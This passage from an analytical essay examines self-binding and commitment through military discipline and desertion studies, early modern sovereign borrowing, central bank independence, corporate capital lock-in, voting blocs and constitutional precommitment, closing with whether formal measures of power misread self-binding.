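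An army can punish soldiers for fleeing only if someone notices who is leaving. Friedman suggests that this explains the bright red coats and rigid lines of the eighteenth-century British army. An officer could see at once if a man in a straight line began to fall back. The coat also made a fugitive easier for a victorious enemy to find, and if he took it off he would have been in his underwear. Friedman admits that he is no expert on the period, and close formations had other uses, such as concentrating the fire of inaccurate muskets.

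Drill works partly by shaping what soldiers expect of each other. A soldier who has practised the same movements hundreds of times alongside the same men has some idea of what they will do when the order comes. If he expects them to hold, he has more reason to hold too.

Commanders can also try to change what soldiers want. The Sacred Band of Thebes reportedly consisted of pairs of male lovers, each of whom would rather accept a slightly higher risk of death than abandon his partner or look like a coward in front of him. According to the traditional story, the Band never ran, and Philip of Macedon's army eventually killed every member.

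### Destroying the retreat

An army can also make running useless by burning the bridge behind it. In the spearmen's case, a runner's chance of surviving a rout might then fall from 30% to 5%, the same as if he had stood. Punishment removes the advantage of running while the line holds, so with both measures he has no reason to run whether he expects the line to hold or break, and he knows that the others are in the same position. Burning the bridge is less effective by itself, because he could still hang back near the river while his comrades fight.

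Burning the bridge also makes defeat more deadly. Suppose the line has an even chance of holding with the bridge intact. A soldier then has a 60% chance of surviving, the average of 90% if the line holds and 30% if it breaks. With the bridge gone, he still has a 90% chance if the line holds, but only a 5% chance if it breaks. Burning the bridge makes him safer only if it raises the line's chance of holding above about 65%.

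The discussion so far has left out the enemy's reaction, but in *The Art of Commitment* the reason for burning bridges is to influence the enemy. Schelling's example is the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine so that an enemy considering an attack would know they couldn't retreat. When Xenophon had to attack a hill, he left its defenders a way out.

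Pecorino (2018), in *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, analyses both tactics as a contest between two sides that choose how much effort to spend. If they are otherwise evenly matched and spend X₁ and X₂, the first side wins with probability

X₁ʳ / (X₁ʳ + X₂ʳ)

where r determines how strongly extra effort affects the result. Burning a bridge means increasing one's own loss in a defeat. A side that does this fights harder and is more likely to win, but Pecorino proves that it is worse off on average for as long as the enemy keeps fighting. It benefits only if the enemy gives up beforehand, which requires r to be above 1.

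For example, let r be 1.5, and suppose each side gains 10 from victory and loses 10 from defeat.

| The first side's loss if defeated | Its chance of winning | Its average payoff, after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | −7.5 |
| 15 | 58% | −9.5 |
| 22 | The enemy concedes | 10 |

Leaving the enemy an escape route is safer. If the first side instead reduces the enemy's loss in defeat from 10 to 5, its own average payoff improves from −7.5 to about −5, and the enemy's payoff also improves. If it reduces the enemy's loss to 2, the enemy concedes.

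Pecorino treats each side as a single player that already fights as hard as is worthwhile for it. But an army whose soldiers would each rather run fights less hard than is worthwhile for the army as a whole. Cutting off their retreat can make such an army more effective even if the enemy never hears about it, because each soldier has more reason to trust the others to stay. In historical cases, it therefore matters whether the commander was trying to influence the enemy or his own soldiers.

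In 310 BC, Agathocles, the ruler of Syracuse in Sicily, slipped out of his besieged city, landed an army in North Africa to attack Carthage, and burned his fleet. According to the ancient historian Diodorus, he wanted his soldiers to see no hope of safety except in victory, and he couldn't spare the men to keep the Carthaginians from capturing the ships. Neither motive involves frightening the enemy. The army won its first major battle against a larger Carthaginian force, but this is weak evidence for the tactic, since Agathocles had a reason to burn the ships even if his men were reliable.

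In 1519, Hernán Cortés had most of his ships run aground on the Mexican coast and stripped. According to popular legend, he burned them so that his men would have to conquer the Aztecs or die. But he kept the sails, rigging and ironwork, which his shipwrights later used for the boats that helped to besiege the Aztec capital, so going home had become slow and difficult but not impossible. He seems to have grounded the fleet mainly because of his own men, whatever the Aztecs made of it. He had recently discovered that supporters of the governor of Cuba were plotting to seize a ship and leave. Grounding the fleet stopped anyone else from trying this and freed the sailors to march inland as soldiers.

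### When is it self-binding?

Agathocles, not his soldiers, decided to burn the fleet, and he turned out to be less tightly bound by it than they were. When the campaign was failing three years later, he escaped to Sicily by sea and left the army behind. His soldiers killed his sons and made terms with Carthage.

The chroniclers disagree about how much Cortés's men consented to losing their ships. Francisco López de Gómara, who wasn't there, wrote that Cortés secretly arranged for the pilots to declare the ships unfit, which would mean that he bound nearly everyone. Bernal Díaz, one of the soldiers, insisted that the men knew about the plan and agreed to it. In that case, the soldiers who agreed bound themselves, while any who still hoped to sail for Cuba were bound by others.

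A volunteer who signs up for three years, knowing that the army will hold him to it, binds himself much as Ulysses did. His reasons may be different, since he may trust his own courage but doubt other people's. He may then want strict discipline because it applies to everyone, and accept its limits on himself on condition that the others are bound too.

Conscription is harder to describe as self-binding, even if the conscript has some choice. During the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union Army could avoid service by hiring a substitute or paying $300, about a year's wages for an average worker. The economist Mark Harrison observes that coercion leaves its victims a choice, but only among options worse than what they had before. A labourer who reported for duty because he couldn't find $300 had made that kind of choice, but the government had bound him.

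A conscript who would have agreed to discipline if asked has still not bound himself. In the spearmen's dilemma, every man would vote for discipline because it raises his chance of surviving from 30% to 90%. This is a reason to think that discipline can serve the people it binds, but it depends on discipline making them safer. If discipline saves the army by getting more soldiers killed, the commanders gain effective control while a soldier who mainly wants to live loses it.

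### Fear of one's own side

According to an estimate that Lyall and Zhukov (2023) cite, nearly a third of armies in conventional wars since 1800 have used *blocking detachments*, units that wait behind the front to stop soldiers from leaving. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025) examines how such pressure affected the Red Army in the Second World War. Most Soviet documents about the blocking units are still secret, so Lyall and Zhukov instead counted the secret police officers whose job was to catch and punish disloyal soldiers. An average division had about ten of these officers, who belonged to the NKVD and its wartime successors.

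Lyall and Zhukov followed 1,048 divisions over 48 months, allowing for differences between divisions, battles and months. When the number of secret police officers doubled, an average division had about two fewer soldiers missing each month and three more killed. The secret police sent more officers where they expected soldiers to flee, which would tend to hide any reduction in flight, so the reduction is probably real. They also sent more to units with more enemy contact, which may explain some of the extra deaths.

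Two divisions that defended Leningrad in the autumn of 1941 illustrate the process. They were similar in size, equipment and organization, and fought side by side in the same army, but the 168th had 57 secret police officers and the 90th had one. Checkpoints on the roads caught men from the 168th and sent them back to the front. The division's commander ordered repeated counterattacks, some without preparatory artillery fire. The 90th counterattacked once in six weeks, while its men slipped away, often at night. In October, 33.9% of the 168th's recorded losses were deaths and 3.7% were men taken prisoner. In the 90th, the figures were 18.9% and 20.2%.

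Lyall and Zhukov found a similar pattern in 526 battles between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking detachments had fewer men missing and more killed and wounded, and their losses were heavier relative to the enemy's. Countries and groups that used blocking detachments won 27.8% of their wars and lost 42%, while those that didn't won 37.3% and lost 30%. Lyall and Zhukov caution that armies may turn to coercion because they are already losing. Even so, coercion doesn't seem to have made soldiers safer, whereas it would in the spearmen's dilemma. The Soviet comparison is less clear on this point, because many of the men who went missing died in German captivity.

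The British army's death sentences in the First World War offer a better way to separate cause from effect. The army passed more than 3,000 but carried out only about 12%, and it announced the executions to the troops but not the commutations. In *The deterrent effect of the death penalty*, Chen (2025) compared what happened in a unit after an execution with what happened after an unannounced commutation. This comparison is fair only if decisions about whom to execute were close to random. Chen found that they had no clear relation to a soldier's rank, age or Irish ethnicity, or to his unit's earlier casualties and desertions.

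Overall, executions did not strongly deter desertion, and executing Irish soldiers seems to have encouraged it. Irish soldiers accounted for 19% of the next absences after an Irish soldier's execution, compared with 13% after a commutation and 11% after a British soldier's execution. Chen argues that many Irish soldiers doubted the legitimacy of the British command, so a comrade's execution caused more resentment than fear.

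These results concern the effect of one more execution when soldiers already knew they could be executed for deserting. Abolishing the death penalty might have had a larger effect. The risk of deserting was also smaller than soldiers probably thought. In *Deter or Spur*, Chen estimates that a deserter had a 3.3% chance of dying, while a soldier who stayed had a 0.5% chance in any given month. Staying for about seven months was therefore as dangerous as deserting.

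### Comrades and volunteers

The Union Army had much weaker powers of punishment. Of its roughly 200,000 deserters, it recovered 80,000 and executed 147. A soldier who cared only about surviving should have deserted, yet about 90% did not. In *Cowards and Heroes*, Costa and Kahn (2001) tried to explain this using the service records of 31,854 white enlisted men in 303 companies.

Each company had about 100 men, usually from the same area, and many had known each other before the war. Soldiers wrote home about who had been brave and who had run, so a deserter risked disgrace in his own town. Costa and Kahn expected this pressure to work best among similar men, and they found that soldiers in companies with a wider mix of ages and occupations were more likely to desert.

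| Condition | Estimated desertion rate |
|---|---|
| Companies as they were | 9.4% |
| No deaths within companies, and Union victory in every major battle | 6.0% |
| All volunteers who joined in 1861 from the most strongly pro-Lincoln counties | 5.4% |
| Companies uniform in birthplace, occupation and age | 1.6% |

No real company was perfectly uniform, so the last figure is an extrapolation well beyond the data. The army also didn't assign men to companies at random, and farming communities that produced uniform companies may have differed from mixed towns in ways the records don't capture.

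Close ties can also help men desert together. Costa and Kahn mention a study by the sociologist Peter Bearman, who found that Confederate soldiers from North Carolina deserted more when the men in their company came from the same area. Loyalty may keep a man in the line while his comrades are committed to fighting, but it gives him less reason to stay if they decide their families need them more than the army does.

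At any given point in their service, volunteers were about 25% less likely to desert than draftees and paid substitutes, after allowing for their backgrounds and companies. The comparison doesn't show whether consenting made them more loyal or whether men who were already loyal volunteered. Roughly half of the Union soldiers who completed three-year terms reenlisted. Their consent is more convincing than a recruit's because they knew what they were agreeing to, although about half of the reenlisters in Costa and Kahn's sample received a bounty for it.

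### Initiative and mission command

An army needs its soldiers to do more than stay in the line. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, studied how Stalin's prewar repression affected the way Soviet soldiers fought. They expected people who had seen the state arrest their neighbours to be less willing to fight for it, but also more afraid of being punished if they didn't.

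In their model, a soldier's willingness to fight is ω, and his commanders order a level of effort ā. Repression r reduces his willingness to ω − αr, where α measures how much it alienates him. He also expects a penalty if he does less than he is told, and δ measures how quickly that penalty grows with repression. He chooses his effort a to minimize

(a − (ω − αr))² + δr(ā − a)²

where the second term applies only if a is below ā. Suppose that α, δ and r are all 1 and that commanders order an effort of 10. A reluctant soldier who would have given 4 without repression now gives 6.5, because he fears punishment. An eager soldier who would have given 12 now gives 11. He is already doing more than his orders require, so the threat adds nothing and he only becomes less willing.

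To test this, Rozenas and colleagues linked the records of about 11.6 million soldiers to the number of political arrests within 10 kilometres of each man's birthplace. They first compared soldiers born in the same 25-kilometre square, then men born on either side of regional borders, where arrests rose abruptly because some local security chiefs were more zealous than others. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of 32 nearby arrests compared with none.

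| Outcome | Same square | Across a border |
|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Received a medal for bravery | −0.7 | −3.1 |

About 21% of the soldiers were killed or wounded and 18% received such a medal, so these changes are substantial. The evidence on flight is statistically weaker. Officers might also have given men from heavily repressed places more dangerous jobs and fewer medals. But their files didn't record how many of a soldier's neighbours the police had arrested, and the pattern also appears among men serving in the same units at the same time.

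Lyall and Zhukov likewise found fewer medals in divisions with more secret police officers. But medals are an imperfect sign of useful initiative. At Leningrad, the disorderly 90th Division earned proportionally more medals than the 168th, and Lyall and Zhukov explain that many of the 90th's men were fighting hard to escape rather than to push the Germans back.

Armies have tried to encourage initiative by giving soldiers back some options. Under *mission command*, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The Prussian army developed the idea in the nineteenth century, and the American and British armies later adopted versions of it. A lieutenant ordered to hold a particular hill has to stay there even if the enemy crosses the river two miles away, but if her orders are to stop the enemy from crossing, she can move her soldiers to the crossing point.

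Whether it helps to bind a lieutenant to a detailed plan depends on how predictable the battle is and how she would use her freedom. Suppose the plan succeeds 80% of the time if the enemy does what the commander expects and 20% of the time otherwise. A lieutenant who chooses her own method succeeds 70% of the time in either case if she tries, and never if she uses her freedom to avoid the fight. If the enemy is 50% likely to do as expected, the plan succeeds half the time, so discretion is better if the chance that she avoids the fight is below about 29%. If the enemy is 90% likely to do as expected, the plan succeeds 74% of the time and is better than discretion even if the lieutenant always tries.

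The Soviet studies measure how coercion affects initiative. They don't test mission command, but they suggest why an army that relies on fear would find mission command hard to adopt. Its officers have learned to avoid acting without orders, and its more reluctant soldiers may leave once nobody is watching them. Mission command still restricts the lieutenant. She may choose another hill or another route, but she can't decide that the crossing isn't worth defending and take her platoon home.

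## Rules that bind rulers, organizations and voters

A ruler is often the strongest party in the country, so nobody can easily hold him to his promises the way an army can hold a much weaker soldier to his. This can cost the ruler money. Suppose he needs a loan of 100 to build a harbour that will bring in 150, and a lender will provide it if he can expect 110 back. If the ruler is free to default, the lender foresees that he could keep the whole 150 and refuses the loan, so the ruler gets nothing. A ruler who cannot default gets the loan and gains 40 after repaying the lender.

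Lenders are rarely certain either way. If this one thinks there is a probability d that the ruler will default, he has to demand a larger repayment, R, to get 110 on average:

(1 − d)R = 110

With a 10% chance of default, R is about 122, and a ruler who repays gains only 28. If the chance is above about 27%, R exceeds the 150 that the harbour brings in, and no loan is possible. The interest rate a government pays is therefore a rough guide to how much lenders trust it, though it also depends on how plentiful money is.

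A ruler who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay. Suppose he can take the same loan every year until he defaults, after which nobody will lend to him. Defaulting saves him 110 now and costs him 40 in every later year. If he values a gain next year at a fraction γ of the same gain this year, he does better to repay when

40γ / (1 − γ) > 110

which requires γ to be above about 0.73. A secure ruler with a γ of 0.9 would lose 360 by defaulting. A ruler who may lose his throne within the year, with a γ of 0.5, would lose only 40, so he keeps the money. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this reasoning to explain why reputation so often failed to restrain early modern kings, who were frequently at war. Reputation also failed when a ruler found somebody else to borrow from. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century,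 once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

### Can an all-powerful ruler bind itself?

An absolute king could pass a law against defaulting, but he could also repeal it. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law, 2005) compares this to the old puzzle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for him to lift. Either he cannot make the stone or he cannot lift it, so there is something he cannot do. A sovereign that can make any law faces the same difficulty with a law that it could never repeal.

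The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to resolve the paradox by distinguishing two kinds of sovereignty, as Suber explains in *Self-Application*. A sovereign with *continuing* omnipotence can make any law except one that limits its own power, so it is always free to change its mind. A sovereign with *self-embracing* omnipotence can also limit its own power, even permanently. Shakespeare's Richard II sees his sovereignty this second way when he gives away his crown with his own hands. In the loan example, only the self-embracing sovereign can commit itself and so get the loan, but it is no longer omnipotent afterwards.

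Suber doubts that any real legislature has self-embracing omnipotence. He argues in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox* that if law ultimately depends on what people accept as law, a rule that one generation declares permanent lasts only as long as enough people are willing to uphold it.

British courts treat Parliament's sovereignty as continuing, which means that no Parliament can bind its successors. Law concludes that the constitutional settlement after 1688 moved the paradox from the Crown to Parliament instead of solving it. He predicted that British courts would accept a statute taking the country out of the European Union, whatever earlier Parliaments had agreed to, and Britain did leave in 2020. Yet investors have lent to the British government for centuries, although Parliament could lawfully have refused to repay them, so something other than a legal bar on default must have reassured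 them.

### England after 1688

The early Stuart kings were known as unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years and did not repay the principal until 1628. The lenders had been reluctant from the start, since the Crown obtained most such loans by threats. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

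After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown could no longer change the terms of its agreements without Parliament's consent or dismiss judges at will. Parliament also assigned particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a large loan to incorporate themselves as the Bank of England, which then managed the government's loan accounts. The historian Macaulay pointed out that the Bank would have had to stop payment at once if the government had stopped paying it interest, so a government that defaulted on old loans would have had trouble using new ones.

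North and Weingast consider the results remarkable:

| | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| **1688** | about £1 million | 6% to 30%, short-term only |
| **1697** | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| **1720–21** | £54 million | 5% |
| **1730–31** | £51.4 million | 3% |

The government still paid 14% on its first long-term loans, in 1693 and 1694, but the rate later fell. A government that wants to borrow much more would normally have to offer a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer from the fall that lenders had come to see the government as much safer.

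They also explain why Parliament did not rob lenders itself. The Crown had to propose any spending and Parliament had to approve it, and independent courts could defend property against both. The commercially minded Whigs who dominated politics also preferred limited government.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, thinks the Stuarts' main problem was that Parliament did not trust them to respect its rights, so it hesitated to grant them taxes. After the Revolution, it granted most taxes for short periods. Cox measures how much this mattered with the formula

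T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

where T is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end in n years, P is the Crown's permanent revenue, and r is the rate at which the Crown discounts the future. William and Mary received about £2.9 million a year, of which only about £0.7 million was permanent. If Parliament could end the rest within a year, and r is 10%, its threat was worth 69% of their income. The figure for James II was 7%.

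William had much less independence than James but much more money. Tax receipts had averaged about £1.5 million a year between 1665 and 1685, and had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Parliament was more willing to fund a king's wars when it could soon stop funding them. William gained effective control over what happened in Europe by accepting limits at home, although Parliament designed most of them.

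### Did the rules reassure the lenders?

Requiring several bodies to agree before the government can default protects lenders only if one of those bodies wants to protect them. Stasavage (2002) points out in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* that most members of Parliament were landowners, who paid taxes to service the debt and could have cut those taxes by defaulting. Giving more bodies a veto can even make default more likely. If revenue suddenly falls and they can't agree on a new tax, the government runs out of money to pay its creditors. In 1715 some French reformers proposed limiting the monarchy so that it could repudiate its debts.

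Stasavage attributes England's good credit to the Whig party. Financiers made up only 10–15% of the House of Commons, but they belonged to a coalition with landowners who wanted their support on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession. Lenders became nervous when the Whigs lost power in 1710. Queen Anne appointed a Tory ministry that year, and the Tories then won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell 20% between July and early November. The government soon had to pay more for long-term loans, and in 1711 it made creditors exchange navy debts, which it was struggling to service, for shares in the new South Sea Company.

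Interest rates fell again when the Whigs returned in 1715, although peace also helped. Stasavage estimates that between 1690 and 1730, rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. The estimate accounts for inflation, the amount borrowed and the general downward trend in rates, but it is based on few loans. If Stasavage is right, having friends in government did more to win lenders' trust than having rules that limited what the government could do.

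The rules still mattered in his account, because they determined how much power the lenders' allies needed. Without the Bank, the Whigs would have had to control every body with a veto to be sure of preventing default. Once the Bank managed the government's payments, they needed to control only one to block any attempt to take away the Bank's privileges. From 1701 to 1708 the Whigs had a majority in the Lords but not in the Commons, and interest rates stayed low.

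Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, question whether lenders rewarded the new constitution. They find that British interest rates remained high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that wider market conditions explain some of the later decline. Britain paid no less to borrow than European countries that protected property less well, and until about 1780 it had less debt per person than Holland. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

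Their evidence seriously weakens the claim that lenders quickly came to trust the government, but it does less damage to the claim that the government gained borrowing power. A ruler who goes from getting no loan to getting one at 14% has gained something, even if 14% is a bad rate. It is hard to tell why he got the loan, because a government whose tax receipts have tripled is a safer borrower even if its promises are no more binding than before. If Cox is right that the new limits on the Crown made Parliament generous, the limits helped the government to borrow, but mostly indirectly.

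### American states that limited their own debts

Many American states bound themselves at different times, which gives researchers more cases to study than England's single revolution. Between 1841 and 1843, nine of the 29 states and territories defaulted on money they had borrowed for canals, railways and banks. Creditors could not sue them in the federal courts. Over the next two decades, 20 states changed their constitutions to restrict borrowing. Illinois, for example, let its legislature borrow up to $50,000 to cover a temporary shortfall. Voters had to approve any larger debt at a general election, unless the money was for repelling an invasion.

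*Do Markets Reward Constitutional Reform?* (Beach, 2017) compared changes in bond prices between states that had adopted such limits and states that had not. Bond prices rose by an average of 2% after reform. They rose by 4–12% in states that had defaulted, but fell by 1–4% in states that had always paid.

Beach suggests that investors took the second group's reforms as bad news. If a state that has never missed a payment suddenly promises to stop borrowing, lenders may suspect that its treasurer knows of a financial problem. Self-binding can therefore reduce other people's trust, because it shows that the agent thought it was necessary.

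The rise in bond prices for defaulting states is better evidence than England's case that lenders value self-imposed limits. But a limit on new debt both shows that a state is serious about paying and leaves fewer creditors competing for the same taxes. Either effect would raise bond prices, and only the first depends on trust.

### Central banks

Governments also make promises about monetary policy. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that even a well-meaning government may produce too much inflation if it sets policy afresh each year. Workers and employers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A government that cares about jobs will be tempted to cause this unexpected inflation.

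Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation is worth 6 to the government, while inflation of π per cent costs it π². If people expect πᵉ, the government gets

6(π − πᵉ) − π²

which is highest when π is 3, whatever people expect.

| Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 3% | 9 |
| 3% | 3% | −9 |
| 3% | 0% | −18 |

The government would do best if people expected no inflation and it then created 3%. But people understand its incentives, so they expect 3% and get it. Because the inflation surprises nobody, it creates no extra jobs, and the government's payoff is −9. If the government could not create inflation, its payoff would be 0. As in the entry game, it loses because others can predict the sensible choice it would make later.

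One remedy is to hand the decision to a central bank whose governor the government cannot instruct or easily dismiss. The economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a governor who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the governor's loss from inflation is 3π² instead of π², she will choose 1%, people will expect 1%, and the government's payoff will be −1 by its own standard. But she will also do less than the government would like when a shock puts many people out of work.

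The evidence fits the theory without proving it. In a 1993 study of rich countries, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that average inflation was lower where central banks were more independent, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez reported in 2020 that legal independence was also associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries. But Adam Posen has argued that countries with low inflation have a financial sector strong enough to demand it and an independent central bank. His argument resembles Stasavage's about the Whigs.

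Turkey is a recent case of a government taking back control of monetary policy. President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, the bank cut interest rates while prices were rising fast, and annual inflation reached about 85% in October 2022. World energy prices contributed, but inflation that year peaked at 9.1% in the United States and 10.6% in the euro area, which both have independent central banks. The size of the difference suggests that independence helps to contain inflation, although it doesn't prevent it.

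### Keeping shareholders' money in the firm

Business partners can't always rely on one another to stay. Suppose five people own equal shares in a mill worth 150 if it keeps running but only 75 if the machinery is sold. In a traditional partnership, any of them can usually leave and demand his share, which would force the sale and give everyone 15 instead of 30. None of them wants this, but a partner may go bankrupt, quarrel with the rest, or die and leave his share to impatient heirs. If each has a 10% chance of having to leave, the chance that all five stay is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a share is worth about 24 on average.

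If they form a corporation instead, each gives up the right to withdraw his capital. Somebody who needs money can still sell his shares to an outsider, but the firm keeps its machinery. Each share is worth 30, and the firm can buy specialized equipment or sign long contracts without the risk that an owner will pull out his capital. The legal scholar Margaret Blair has argued that this *capital lock-in* was one of the main attractions of incorporation for nineteenth-century businesses. It matters even more for large firms, because among a hundred partners somebody would almost certainly want to leave.

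Owners who give up the right to withdraw their capital give managers more power over them. Partners who can take their money out can easily discipline a bad manager, while shareholders have to outvote him or sell at whatever price the shares will fetch under his management. Managers can also waste capital that owners cannot withdraw, and investors who expect that will not buy shares. These investors face the same problem as the harbour lender, so corporations usually have to bind their managers as well, with audits, voting rights and legal duties.

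Lock-in is sometimes involuntary. The Dutch East India Company's charter of 1602 promised investors that they could withdraw their money after ten years. When the ten years were up, the company got the Dutch government's permission not to pay them out, so investors who wanted to leave had to find a buyer for their shares. The company kept capital for its forts and ships in Asia, but the investors had agreed to give up withdrawal for only ten years.

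### Voting blocs

Voters can gain power by giving up the right to vote as they please. A vote is decisive if changing it would change the result. The *Penrose–Banzhaf index* measures a voter's power as the probability that her vote is decisive when everyone else is equally likely to vote either way. The index assumes random voting because the issues that will come up are unknown.

When five voters decide by majority, each is decisive if the other four split evenly. This happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote, so each voter has a power of 6/16 = 0.375. Suppose three of the voters agree to hold a private vote before each decision and then all vote with its majority. Because three votes out of five always win, the private vote determines every outcome. A member of the three is decisive if the other two disagree, which happens in 2 of the 4 ways they can vote. Each member's power therefore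 rises to 0.5, and the power of the two outsiders falls to 0, although they still have one vote each.

Each member now gets the result she wants 75% of the time, up from about 69%. In return, she must vote against her own preference whenever the other two outvote her in private. If both outsiders agree with her, her side would have won three to two without the agreement. This happens to one of the three members on about 19% of issues. Each time, the outvoted member would do better to break the agreement, so the bloc will last only if something makes her keep it.

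Whig leaders in London could influence who stood as a candidate, and members who defied them risked losing their places. In the surviving voting records for the period, more than 85% of members of the Commons never crossed party lines. Between 1708 and 1710 a Whig majority raised the tax on income from land, even though most Whigs were landowners. Stasavage thinks the landowners accepted the tax in exchange for the financiers' votes on other issues.

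A bloc gains some of its power by taking it from others. In the five-voter example, average power falls from 0.375 to 0.3. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains that under random voting a simple majority vote without blocs always gives the highest average, because it satisfies as many voters as possible. Blocs sometimes turn a minority into a winning side. Gelman works through the possibilities for nine voters:

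| Arrangement | Power of a bloc member | Power of an outsider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

When three of the nine voters form the first bloc, they gain power at the expense of the other six. The six can then recover some of their power by forming two more blocs, which raises each one's power from 0.156 to 0.250 and lowers that of the original three to the same level. All nine then have less power than the 0.273 they each started with. Each move was reasonable, since everyone who joined a bloc gained power by joining it at the time.

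The voters create their dilemma by binding themselves to blocs, even though binding themselves is how the soldiers escape the spearmen's dilemma. The voters could all agree to disband their blocs, but any three of them would then have a reason to form one again. Gelman suggests this may help explain why political coalitions keep forming and breaking up even when nobody's opinions change. He also finds that the best size for a single bloc among n unorganized voters is about 1.4 times the square root of n, or 14 members in an assembly of 100. A larger bloc would win more often, but each member would have less say in what it did.

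These figures depend on the assumption that members are as likely to disagree with each other as with outsiders. People usually form blocs with people who already agree with them. Such a bloc seldom forces its members to vote against their wishes, but it also changes fewer results, because they would often have voted together anyway.

### Constitutions

Philosophers have long compared constitutions to the ropes that held Ulysses. Elster quotes an early version from Spinoza, who noted that kings often tell their judges to apply the established law even against the king. Judges who later refuse an unlawful order are obeying the king, just as Ulysses' crew obeyed him by ignoring his pleas to be untied.

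The comparison is harder to apply to a democracy, because most people living under a constitution did not write it. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a country that believes in government by consent can let a centuries-old agreement restrict what its citizens consent to now. He answers that some restrictions make collective decisions possible. A group cannot decide anything until it has settled who may vote and how to count the votes, and it would never finish deciding if the losers could reopen those questions after every vote. By making the procedure hard to change, the founders gave later generations an ability to decide collectively that they would otherwise have lacked.

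The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that constitutional rules are not really precommitment. According to *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009), he argued that majority rule sets how people decide without excluding any particular decision, while Ulysses' ropes were meant to exclude one. A list of rights that judges enforce does exclude particular decisions, but Waldron denies that it resembles the ropes. His reason is that Ulysses knew the Sirens' song would overwhelm his judgement, while citizens who want to change a constitution are usually no less rational than those who wrote it and simply disagree with them. Waldron sees no reason to treat the earlier majority's opinion as what the people really think.

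Waldron adds that Ulysses's crew had an exact instruction to follow, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles. A country that asks judges to decide what its principles require is relying on their opinions rather than carrying out its own earlier decision. He accepts that whole countries sometimes panic, but thinks a compulsory delay would deal with that, much as Schelling's period of notice protects someone from a passing craving.

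Kis replies that Waldron's objections would also rule out elected legislatures, which Waldron supports, because representatives are a tiny minority of citizens, often disagree with the majority and use their own judgement. Kis argues that people can have good reason to bind themselves to a procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions, even if they never expect to act irrationally. This answers the complaint that constitutions treat later voters as temporarily mad. The argument is less persuasive to someone who expects judges to make worse decisions than voters, and people who disagree about rights often also disagree about which group decides better.

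The cases in this section mostly support Elster's later view that politicians try to bind other people. Parliament bound the king, the Whigs used the Bank to bind the Tories, and the Dutch East India Company bound its investors. In Illinois, the voters who approved the debt limit mainly bound their legislature, and they gave themselves and later voters the final say over large loans.

*Ulysses Rebound* argues that both sides of this debate wrongly assume that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. The argument seems right for lenders, since a buyer of Illinois bonds has no reason to care who imposed the limit as long as it holds. But who imposed it still matters to the people who live under it. A rule can make a state better able to borrow and still leave later taxpayers with debts they would not have chosen, or with fewer canals than they would have wanted.

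A government can also bind itself too tightly. Law calls this *overcommitment* and thinks scholars have neglected it because they worry mainly about governments that cannot bind themselves enough. Suppose the harbour-building ruler faces a 10% chance of invasion. If he has to repay 110 whatever happens, he may have to give the lender his last coins during an invasion. The lender would be just as willing to accept 122 in peacetime and nothing during an invasion, because that also averages about 110, and the ruler could then keep his money when he most needed it.

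Such an exception works only if somebody other than the ruler decides what counts as an invasion. Law thinks courts can do this, holding governments to enough of their promises to make them trustworthy without crippling them. But courts have no armies, and their power depends on a reputation for fair judgments that people will carry out. A court will lose the lenders' trust if it excuses the government too readily, but the government may ignore an order to pay in the middle of a war.

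## Do the measures misread self-binding?

A ruler who cannot default gets the loan for his harbour, while one who can default gets nothing. Cases like this suggest a simple charge against the formal measures of power:

1. Self-binding can increase an agent's effective control.
2. When an agent loses options, its score on the measures may fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise.
3. A measure misreads power if an agent's control rises and its score does not.

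If all three claims are true, the measures misread self-binding.

The earlier cases support the claim about control. The claim about scores is weaker than it looks, because its proof assumes that the remaining actions have the same results as before and, for some measures, that the agent always chooses well. People often bind themselves because one of these assumptions is false. For example, the bank manager wants robbers to react to her time lock, and the Christmas saver doesn't trust herself in October. We therefore need to score particular cases to test whether the measures misread self-binding.

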